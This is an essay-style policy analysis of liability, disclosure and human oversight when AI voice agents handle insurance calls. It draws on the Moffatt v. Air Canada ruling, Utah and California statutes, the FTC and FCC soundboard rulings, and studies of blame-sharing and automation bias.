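Naming a responsible office helps the customer only if the insurer can't then blame the employee who read out the wrong deadline or the software that suggested it. Supporters of deployer liability want to rule out both. They think the insurer should answer for every refusal and for everything said on its behalf in all five versions of the call, and that the customer should get compensation without anyone having to work out how much of it was AI. They treat disclosure as a separate, smaller duty. A company would owe a penalty for forgetting to disclose AI, but even perfect disclosure wouldn't excuse it from paying for a wrong deadline.

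The main argument for holding the insurer responsible is that it controls the arrangement. It chooses the software, decides how many calls each supervisor monitors, and sets the rules on departing from the prompts. It also keeps any money it saves by checking less. The customer had no say in any of this. The operator probably had none either, and couldn't afford to compensate many customers.

The law already treats the refusal itself much like this. If the policy covers the flood damage, the insurer owes the money whether a handler or a model refused the claim. Holding the insurer responsible for wrong statements is harder, because courts often ask whether somebody was careless, and an insurer might argue that a machine's mistake wasn't its own.

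### Rules against blaming the AI

Air Canada made an argument like this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel, as a page linked from the answer explained. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of buying the first ticket, but the airline wouldn't refund the difference.

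Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

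Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and the airline was liable anyway, so the ruling didn't depend on a label. Rivers also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This is a problem for notices that warn AI content may contain errors, since they leave the checking to the customer.

However, the airline wasn't automatically liable for the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Two of these conditions could make the mix of human and AI work matter again for an insurer. In version B, the insurer could argue that it took reasonable care because a trained employee saw every sentence before saying it. In version E, it could argue that a customer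 who heard "this is an AI system and it may make mistakes" shouldn't have relied on the deadline. A disclosure could reduce what the insurer owes, which is the opposite of what supporters of deployer liability want.

A stricter rule would avoid both arguments by making the insurer honour any deadline it gave, however careful it had been. The insurer would then pay for some mistakes that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. It might respond by programming the AI not to discuss deadlines at all, which would protect customers from wrong answers but leave them less informed.

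The case also has little authority over other courts. Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked or provide a copy of the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might do better. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, said the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't come from a small-claims court.

Utah and California have put similar principles into legislation. Utah lawmakers replaced their first version, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), after about a year. Under the current version, Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company accused of breaking consumer protection law can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement, committed the act or helped to commit it.

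Utah's law covers disclosure in a separate section, and the duty is much lighter. A company that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose this only if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as giving medical or financial advice. A company whose AI identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation can't be penalized for non-disclosure, but it remains liable for what the AI tells the customer.

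The Utah rule may not cover every mixed case, because it defines generative AI as a system that produces its output with "limited or no human oversight". One supervisor for twelve calls probably counts as limited oversight, but the employee in version B sees each sentence first, so that software may fall outside the definition. This shouldn't help the insurer much. It would have to show that an employee properly oversaw the AI, but then the mistake would look like the employee's, and employers are normally responsible for those. A bigger limit is that the rule only covers laws enforced by Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, so it may not apply to a dispute over an insurance claim.

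California's AB 316 is broader, because it applies to civil claims for harm in general. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) lists a 78 to 0 vote in the Assembly and dates the law to 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Lawmakers worried that courts would otherwise struggle with such cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that liability often depends on whether harm was foreseeable, and that AI systems that learn can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers foresee. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) said that AI has no liability insurance or bank account, and that a negligent owner can't blame the dog for a bite. The bill's opponents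 included the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were partly at fault. Late Senate amendments clarified how the bill affects such defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). The insurer therefore can't blame the AI for the wrong deadline, but it can argue that the customer would have missed the real one anyway.

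AB 316 stops companies from shifting the blame to software, but they can still try to shift it to people. The insurer would gain little by blaming its own employees, because it is normally liable for their mistakes. If the operator works for an outside call centre, however, the insurer could argue that the operator should have noticed the error and that the call centre should bear part of the loss.

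No well-known ruling from 2025 or 2026 has tested AB 316, or the reasoning in Moffatt, on a mixed call. A San Francisco court is handling twelve coordinated cases against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that these rely on traditional product liability claims, which allege that a product was unreasonably dangerous. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so the cases may not settle how an insurer should share responsibility with the company that supplied its voice agent.

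### The moral crumple zone

Liability rules determine who pays the customer, but employers, prosecutors and the press may still blame somebody else. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the automated system. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

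One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Their mistake was serious, but the control room had given them misleading information about the water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. Early press coverage focused on human error.

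Aviation rules can have a similar effect. In the US, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although people are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency. If the autopilot meets this standard and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

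An insurer could judge version D in the same way. If an alert sounded on time but the supervisor was busy with another of the twelve calls, the software worked as designed and the supervisor missed the alert. The insurer might then discipline the supervisor without asking whether twelve calls were too many.

People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could detect an overdose only if the patient felt pain, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had also spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish's comparison suggests that operators are most exposed if a failure becomes news quickly and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. The supervisor in version D, who can press a button to take over, fits this description quite well.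 Version E has no operator to blame for the call, though people could blame the claims handler for approving the refusal.

A more recent example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver could face charges.

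Federal investigators reported two months later, in preliminary findings, that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off because the car was in autonomous mode. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*). The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

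The driver's job was to watch the road, so the driver deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed that job, and it is doubtful whether anyone can watch a car drive itself for hours and then react within seconds. Elish's cases can't show how common this pattern is, because she chose them to illustrate it.

### Experiments on shared mistakes

Awad and colleagues tested whether people blame humans more than machines when both make a mistake. Participants read invented stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a monitor to step in if the driver made a mistake, and each could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant stories, the driver failed to swerve and the monitor failed to step in. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

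The first study had 786 participants. The table shows the average ratings from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper.

| Driver | Monitor | Blame on the driver | Blame on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A human monitor got about the same blame for failing to correct a machine (73) as for failing to correct another human (74). But a machine driver got less blame with a human monitor (57) than with a machine monitor (68). Participants therefore blamed the machine less without blaming the human more, which differs from the image of a crumple zone, where the human absorbs the machine's blame. The lower blame for the machine would still be convenient for the company that built it.

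In other stories, the driver was driving safely until the monitor steered the car into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed a machine monitor (84) nearly as much as a human one (87), which suggests that people don't generally excuse machines.

A second study included a fully automated car with a passenger who had no part in the driving. The passenger's average rating was 33, compared with 70 for a person whose job was to monitor the car. The rating for the car and its maker was 76 without a monitor and 60 with one. Much of the extra blame on the monitor is fair, because the passenger had no duty to watch the road. But adding a person who failed to prevent the crash also made the car and its maker look less responsible, even though the car made the same mistake.

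The size of the effect varied a lot. Participants blamed humans about 17 points more than machines in each of the first two studies, and 11 points more when the researchers presented the story as a newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who also read realistic articles, the difference was only 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient with carmakers, but their best sample only weakly supports that worry.

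Later results are mixed. In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants read similar stories and tended to blame the machine driver more than the human, whichever was in charge. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human and a machine acted independently. In the first two, participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine.

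These differences may depend on what people think the human should have done. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that participants shifted blame to others as a driver or soldier became less involved in the harm. But people can also blame somebody who has no control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that participants held users of driverless cars responsible because they expected the users to foresee the possible consequences, not because they thought the users had more control over the driving.

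Phone calls about insurance are very different from fatal crashes. A closer comparison is the smart-reply experiment in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), which Hancock and colleagues cite. In that experiment, the AI drew blame away from a person. Student participants each had ten minutes to agree with a partner on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, so that some pairs agreed and others didn't. Half the participants used WhatsApp, and half used Google Allo, which suggested smart replies.

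Participants then divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages. When the pair had failed to agree, WhatsApp users assigned 83.5% to their partner on average, while Allo users assigned 64%. These Allo users also trusted their partner more than the WhatsApp users did. When the pair had agreed, the partner's share was almost the same with either app.

The partner never used a smart reply in either app, so participants assigned responsibility to an AI system that hadn't written any of the partner's messages. The effect looks strong, but each of the two groups that failed to agree had only 24 people. WhatsApp users could only choose between themselves and their partner, whereas Allo users could also assign a share to the AI. Having that third option may by itself have drawn some responsibility away from the partner.

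Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on a study of drivers who used an AI assistant. Participants credited the assistant for good outcomes more often than they blamed it for bad ones. Hohenstein and Jung found the reverse, as participants assigned the AI a significant share of the responsibility only when the conversation failed. It would be risky to predict from either study how the insurer's customers would react.

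### How a label could shift the blame

The experiments suggest a problem with describing version D as "human-supervised". The phrase implies that somebody had the job of catching mistakes, so a customer who heard the wrong deadline may well ask why the supervisor didn't catch it. The supervisor may be a low-paid employee who was dealing with another call. They could get the blame for a failure that the insurer made likely by giving one person twelve calls to watch.

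A more specific label would be fairer to the supervisor. If the customer hears that one employee is watching twelve calls, they are less likely to assume that the employee was listening.

An "AI" label could have the opposite effect and make the insurer look less responsible, as if the software had acted on its own. The evidence for this is weaker. Participants in Hohenstein and Jung's experiment could assign responsibility to themselves, their partner or the AI, but not to a company. In Awad and colleagues' research, participants gave the car and its manufacturer similar ratings, so people who blame a machine may be just as ready to blame the company behind it. But that company had built the car, whereas an insurer's customer might blame the supplier of the voice agent, or nobody in particular.

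Deployer liability makes these shifts in blame less harmful to the customer, because the insurer has to pay no matter who is blamed. It protects the operator less. The insurer could compensate the customer and then dismiss the supervisor, and a prosecutor can charge an operator without charging the company, as happened in the Tempe case. Protecting operators would take separate rules on discipline, and applying them fairly would require some measure of what each operator contributed.

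### What the customer learns during the call

The main objection to relying on deployer liability is that it gives the customer no information during the call. Compensation comes later, if at all. Moffatt got a ruling 15 months after the chatbot's wrong answer, and had a screenshot of that answer as proof. A customer on the phone usually has no recording. They may never find out the deadline was wrong, or may decide the claim isn't worth the effort.

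If few customers claim, the insurer also has less reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose it gives 1,000 customers the wrong deadline and each loses $600. If 20 of them get compensation, the insurer pays $12,000 for $600,000 of harm. Fixing the software could easily cost more than $12,000.

Liability also does little about deception that causes no financial loss. A customer who confides in what they think is a sympathetic employee may feel foolish afterwards, but has no obvious damages to claim. A right to reach a person, like the one in AB 1609, does little to help customers who think they are already talking to one.

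Supporters can reply that a label wouldn't have given Moffatt the right information either. A customer who knows that an AI system is talking still can't tell whether the appeal deadline it gives is correct. But an insurer that has to pay for wrong deadlines can have its system take the deadline directly from the customer's file. Low claim rates are a real problem, but regulators can reduce it by taking action themselves, as they can under Utah's rule, which applies to laws that a public agency enforces.

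Supporters can also accept a short disclosure that prevents deception but leaves out the details of who did what. In version E, the AI system might say, "This is an AI system. We stand behind what it tells you and will text you the appeal deadline." That takes about eight seconds to say, and the text message gives the customer written evidence like Moffatt's. If the insurer honours the deadline in the message, the customer has much less need to know whether an employee or a model supplied it.

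This reply is convincing for deadlines and fares, where the company can correct the mistake with money or an extension, but weaker when the harm is hard to undo. If a health insurer's AI system wrongly tells a patient that their policy doesn't cover an urgent treatment, the patient may go without it, and a payment a year later won't restore their health. The patient would have been better off knowing during the call that the answer came from a model and that they could ask a person to check it.

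## The soundboard dispute: is a call human if a person is pressing the buttons?

Between 2009 and 2024, US regulators had to decide whether a call counts as human because a person controls it. The dispute began with telemarketers who used recorded clips and ended with a ruling on AI voices. Regulators first exempted calls using recorded clips on the understanding that a person was in charge, then switched to a rule under which the person's involvement makes no difference.

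In a soundboard call, a live operator plays recorded clips instead of speaking. The operator listens to the recipient and presses a button to play the next question or answer. If no clip fits, the operator can break in and talk. In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, Wilkins (2018), a federal appeals judge, lists the industry's reasons for using the technology: recordings give information and disclaimers accurately, improve a call centre's performance and lower its costs, and let companies employ people whose accent or disability makes them hard to understand by phone.

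An operator with a soundboard can also run several calls at once. If each call lasts five minutes, an operator who takes one at a time handles 12 an hour. Running three at a time raises that to 36 and cuts the labour cost per call by two-thirds.

### The 2009 exemption

In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, tightened its telemarketing rule to require companies to get a person's written consent before making any sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". The FTC thought sales calls invaded people's privacy more "when there is no human being on the other end of the line". According to *Memorandum Opinion* (Mehta, 2017), an earlier ruling in the same case, the consent requirement and related restrictions made marketing by robocall prohibitively expensive. Soundboard companies therefore needed their calls to count as live.

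Before the new requirement took effect, a telemarketing company called Call Assistant asked FTC staff for their opinion, telling them that its operators heard every word the recipient said, decided what to play in response, and could interrupt any recording at any time. On 11 September 2009, the FTC official Lois Greisman replied that the rule didn't prohibit these calls. Greisman reasoned that the recipient of an ordinary robocall has nobody to interact with, whereas Call Assistant used a live agent who "controls the content and continuity of what is said".

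The exemption applied only to companies that worked the way Call Assistant described, with an operator who stayed on the call throughout. Call Assistant hadn't mentioned that one operator might handle several calls, and Greisman's letter didn't set a limit or require companies to report how they staffed their calls.

### The 2016 reversal

The FTC then began to receive complaints that the clips didn't answer people's questions, that nobody came on the line when they asked for a person, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. Staff found that companies routinely had operators hold more than one conversation at once, and that these companies were citing the 2009 letter as a defence when consumers sued them.

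In February 2016, a telemarketing trade group acknowledged to FTC staff that operators frequently handled several calls at once. A trade group representative also said no call centre would use soundboards if each operator could take only one call at a time, because the equipment was worth buying only if it increased the number of calls. This makes it hard to believe that clear speech and accurate disclaimers were the main attraction, since a call centre would get both even without simultaneous calls.

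On 10 November 2016, Greisman withdrew the 2009 letter, effective 12 May 2017. Staff had originally treated the clips as a substitute for the operator's own voice, but nobody can hold several conversations at once in their own voice. Greisman also gave the simpler reason that soundboard calls deliver prerecorded messages, whoever presses the button.

A limit of one call per operator would have dealt with the problem of divided attention, but the voice would still have been a recording. FTC staff considered and rejected this limit, as Saunders and Carter (2019) explain in *In Opposition to the Petition for Declaratory Ruling*. Staff thought a company could comply with the limit by having an operator play a sales offer and transfer anyone who said yes. That call would be just like an ordinary robocall, and having a person rather than a computer start the recording "makes little difference from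 the call recipient's perspective".

### The industry's lawsuit

The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued the FTC in January 2017. It argued that the agency should have consulted the public before changing its position. It also objected on free speech grounds that charities needed written consent to use recordings in calls to new donors, but not in calls to previous donors.

Mehta ruled for the FTC in April 2017. He held that staff had only interpreted an existing rule, which doesn't require consultation, and that the restrictions on speech were valid. A year later the appeals court voted two to one to set this decision aside and dismiss the case. Wilkins wrote for the majority that the 2016 letter was advice from staff, not a final decision by the FTC, so the association couldn't challenge it in court yet. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019, as Mauro and Coyle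 (2019) reported in *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*.

The dissenting judge, Patricia Millett, thought the companies deserved a ruling because they had to either shut down much of their business or risk heavy penalties. The maximum penalty was roughly $40,000 per violation, and the FTC's lawyer had told the court that each call would count as a violation, so 1,000 calls could cost a company about $40 million. After the appeal, the FTC (2018) told marketers that its staff still regarded soundboard calls as robocalls.

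Neither court decided whether a call made of clips counts as prerecorded, so no court had yet properly considered the industry's best argument, that a person was in control.

### Control of the conversation or the nature of the voice

Two companies made that argument under a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The FCC administers the act, which requires consent for calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message". The companies were NorthStar, which sells home security systems, and Yodel, which had made calls on NorthStar's behalf. They were facing a lawsuit under the act, and in 2019 they asked the FCC to rule that it didn't cover soundboard calls.

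Yodel argued that the law was aimed at messages recorded from start to finish. National Law Review reports that the clips in Yodel's calls were "specifically selected and presented by a human operator in real-time". An earlier National Law Review article quotes a soundboard company's argument that recipients benefit too, because they can interact with a person whose voice is easy to understand. On this view, the recording is just how the operator talks. Someone who can't speak and types into a speech device is still the one having the conversation, and few people would call that a robocall.

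Saunders and Carter, writing for the National Consumer Law Center and seven other groups, replied that the law is about the voice, not who controls it. They thought cutting Yodel's recording into pieces made no difference, since the pieces together made one sales message. They also cited a 1991 Senate report explaining that a live caller could ask for consent and then switch to a recording. This isn't quite a soundboard call, because the caller hands over to the recording instead of using it to converse, but it suggests that lawmakers didn't think a person on the line made consent unnecessary.

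In another filing, the National Consumer Law Center pointed out that recorded sales calls must already let people opt out by speaking or pressing a key, so a call can be interactive and still count as recorded.

The facts of the lawsuit against Yodel and NorthStar, as Saunders and Carter describe them, hurt the industry's case. Yodel made 77,912,856 soundboard calls for NorthStar. The calls produced at most 17,000 leads and 150 new customers, or one customer for about every 520,000 calls. According to Manatt's *Sounding Out Stakeholders on Soundboard Technology*, Yodel told the FCC that the live agent was on the call from the start, but the federal court in Oklahoma found that a computer dialled the number, detected whether someone had answered, and only then passed the call to an operator in India.

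The operators also had to follow a script that set the order in which they pressed the buttons. When the plaintiff, Braver, asked which company was calling, the operator played a clip asking whether Braver was a US citizen. Braver answered and asked again which company was calling, and the operator then played a clip asking whether the home had at least two bedrooms. The operator may well have heard every word, but didn't control the conversation in any useful sense.

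In July 2019, the court ruled that the calls needed consent and held both Yodel and NorthStar liable for them. The FCC's consumer affairs bureau also rejected both companies' petitions on 18 December 2020. According to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021), the bureau reasoned that the calls still use a prerecorded voice even if a human has to select the clips. The bureau discussed only calls to home lines, but Mintz notes that the restriction on calls to mobile phones uses the same wording.

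### AI voices with a person on the line

The FCC applied this reasoning to AI in February 2024, ruling that AI-generated voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", so companies need prior consent to call people with them. The FCC also refused to exempt technology that claims to be equivalent to a live agent. LexBlog (2024) connects this refusal to a question the commission had asked a few months earlier about AI calls that work like live conversations with a human. By citing its soundboard ruling, the FCC made clear that a live agent on the call wouldn't change the result. The FCC noted that no commenter had opposed these conclusions.

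A company that makes such a call must also say at the beginning who is responsible for it, which helps a customer who wants to complain. It doesn't have to say that the voice is AI, though the FCC's later proposal would have required this.

The table compares the two tests. Under the 2009 test, a call is live if an operator controls what the recipient hears. Under the FCC's test, it is live if a person is speaking.

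| Call | Does a person control what the recipient hears? | Is a person speaking live? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundboard, one call per operator | Yes, unless a script decides the order of the clips | No |
| Soundboard, several calls per operator | Only partly | No |
| Version B: employee reads out AI's sentences | Only if the employee is free to change them | Yes |
| Version C: employee types, synthetic voice speaks | Yes | No |
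| Version C: employee speaks, software alters the accent | Yes, apart from the accent | Probably |
| Version D: AI talks, employee watches twelve calls | No | No |

Version D fails both tests because a supervisor of twelve calls doesn't hear every word and the AI system decides what to say. The insurer therefore couldn't have relied on the 2009 letter. Under the FCC's ruling, the insurer needs consent whether the supervisor watches twelve calls or one, so this rule gives it no reason to hire more supervisors.

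Consent may not be much of an obstacle to this call. The FTC's rule covers only telemarketing, and explaining a refused claim isn't telemarketing. Mintz also describes an FCC exemption for non-telemarketing calls to home lines, with a limit of three in 30 days. The insurer would need consent to call a mobile phone, but it could ask for this on the claim form. The ruling covers only outbound calls, so it doesn't apply if the customer phones the insurer.

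In version C, the result depends on the software. If the employee types and a synthetic voice reads the words out, the voice is artificial and the employee's control doesn't matter. This is the hardest case for the FCC's test, because an employee who types replies to one customer at a time does everything that Call Assistant promised in 2009, yet the law treats the call like one with no employee.

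If the employee speaks and software changes the accent, the call probably counts as live. JD Supra interprets the 2024 ruling as depending on whether "a real person speaking in real time" is on the call. But the FCC didn't mention accent software, so an opponent could argue that the altered voice is artificial.

There is a reason to treat the two kinds of software differently, even though both can help an employee whom customers struggle to understand. An employee who is speaking, even in an altered voice, can talk to only one customer at a time, while one who types or presses buttons can switch between several. The FCC's test therefore roughly limits how many calls each employee can handle at once, and customers don't need to inspect the call centre to benefit from it.

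The test works less well for version B. An employee who has to read out every prompt is speaking live, so the call needs no consent under the FCC's ruling, even though the employee may have no more control over the call than Yodel's operators did.

### Whether a limit of one call per operator could have worked

The 2009 letter exempted calls only if the operator contributed enough. How much operators contributed depended partly on how many calls they were handling, which the recipient couldn't see. A recipient who got an irrelevant answer couldn't tell whether the operator was busy with another call, wasn't paying attention or had no suitable clip. The FTC took seven years to change its position, and had to rely on complaints, press reports and meetings with the industry to find out what was happening.

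The soundboard dispute is good evidence for a yes/no rule and against exempting a company because it has a person on the line. It is also evidence against a graded scale if companies choose their own level and nobody checks it. The dispute was about consent rather than labels, but a company that would misdescribe its staffing to avoid asking for consent might also do so to avoid an AI label.

Describing who or what did each task works somewhat better. The two sides mostly agreed that a person chose the clips and that the voice was recorded, and a notice could have said both. Recipients would then have known why the voice sounded fluent but the answers didn't fit. However, "a person is choosing these recordings" would also have been true of an operator handling three calls at once, so the notice would have needed to include the number of calls. Regulators would still have had to decide whether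 the company needed consent.

The Oklahoma ruling supports deployer liability. NorthStar hired another company, whose operators worked in another country, and was still liable for the calls. The court didn't need to work out how much the operators had contributed.

However, the FTC never tried a limit of one call per operator, so the episode may show only that vague permissions fail. Staff could have made the limit an explicit condition and required companies to log when each operator's calls began and ended, so that an inspector could easily spot overlapping calls. The Soundboard Association had argued that the practices people complained about broke the industry's own code of conduct, and that the FTC should punish only the companies responsible. If a few large penalties had made the rest comply, honest companies could have kept using soundboards to employ people with speech disabilities.

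Limiting how many calls an operator handles at once could plausibly reduce divided attention, but an operator with only one call can still give useless answers. The operator who left Braver's questions unanswered had a fixed script to follow, which a limit wouldn't have changed. A limit would also have needed a second rule that operators must be free to depart from the script, and an inspector couldn't check that from a log of call times.

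The industry's account of its costs is another reason for doubt. If the trade group representative was right, call centres would have complied with a strict limit mainly by giving up soundboards. In Version D, the insurer likewise saves on staff only if each supervisor watches several calls. A limit of four calls per supervisor would preserve some of the savings, but regulators would need to know how many mistakes a person can catch while watching four calls.

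## How much a supervising operator contributes

Describing an AI system as "human-supervised" is misleading if the supervisor rarely catches its mistakes. For decades, researchers have studied how well people catch a system's mistakes, first with pilots and control room staff and more recently with doctors, programmers and others who check an AI system's work. Some reviewers remove most of the mistakes, while others miss more than half or replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

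### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias can lead an operator to make what researchers call commission errors and omission errors. An operator makes a commission error by following a bad suggestion despite evidence against it, as when a claims handler approves a refusal over a supposedly missing receipt that is in the file. An operator makes an omission error by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The employee in version B mainly risks commission errors, because the software keeps suggesting things to say. The supervisor in version D mainly risks omission errors, because they may not look at a call until an alert sounds.

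The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Operators who no longer do the routine work lose practice, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Meanwhile, they have to watch a system that rarely fails, a tiring task that people do badly. Bainbridge also noted that companies install automation because it outperforms the operator, and then ask that operator to judge whether it is working properly.

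This could easily happen at the insurer. An employee who explains refusals all day soon memorizes the appeal deadlines and immediately notices a wrong one. After two years of supervising AI calls, the same employee may need to look the deadlines up, and a newly hired supervisor may never have learned them.

### Policies that require human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for meaningful human involvement. Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect of them.

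Some of this evidence shows people trusting a system too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. But people also overrule good recommendations. In several parts of the US, judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Some judges also made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

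The judges had the authority to disagree, one of the usual legal tests of meaningful involvement, but having it didn't improve their decisions. Green was also sceptical of the other tests. Explaining how an algorithm works can increase people's trust in its wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe and lets managers and suppliers blame the operator when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

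Green also cites a more encouraging study, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's review predates modern chatbots and covers government decisions, so it can't establish how well an insurer's employees would supervise a voice agent.

### How many errors people catch

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which reviewers were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product with that many errors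 might soon lose doctors' trust, so these figures may not apply to normal practice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Experts did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the AI's ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, but also rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

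These rates help explain why overrides can do harm. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 claims, and a handler with the experts' rates overrules it whenever they disagree. The handler corrects 22 mistakes but reverses 95 correct decisions, so total mistakes rise from 50 to 123. The handler would reduce the total only if the model were wrong about more than 18.5% of claims. But some mistakes are worse than others. If the handler sees only proposed refusals, the 95 reversals are payments the insurer didn't owe, which harm the insurer but not those customers.

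Operators may also not realise how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. How often they found defects varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. So a supervisor who sincerely reports that the calls went well may not have noticed what went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human judgement to evaluate their work.

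How much an operator contributes also depends on how much effort a correction takes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. In version B, reading out a wrong deadline takes no extra work, but correcting it means opening the file and finding the right date while the customer waits.

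Skipping a check can be rational. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Full checking therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The insurer could do the same calculation for refusals, but it would check too little if it left out the harm to customers.

### When review works

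Other studies show that review can make a big difference. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that turns medical consultations into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions were harder to catch than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

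In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant that cited the case documents, their accuracy improved by 6% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

Evidence from real clinics is also more encouraging than the laboratory results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects rarely used AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use. In a trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This makes it unlikely that the doctors simply copied the AI, though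 they could still have accepted a few wrong suggestions.

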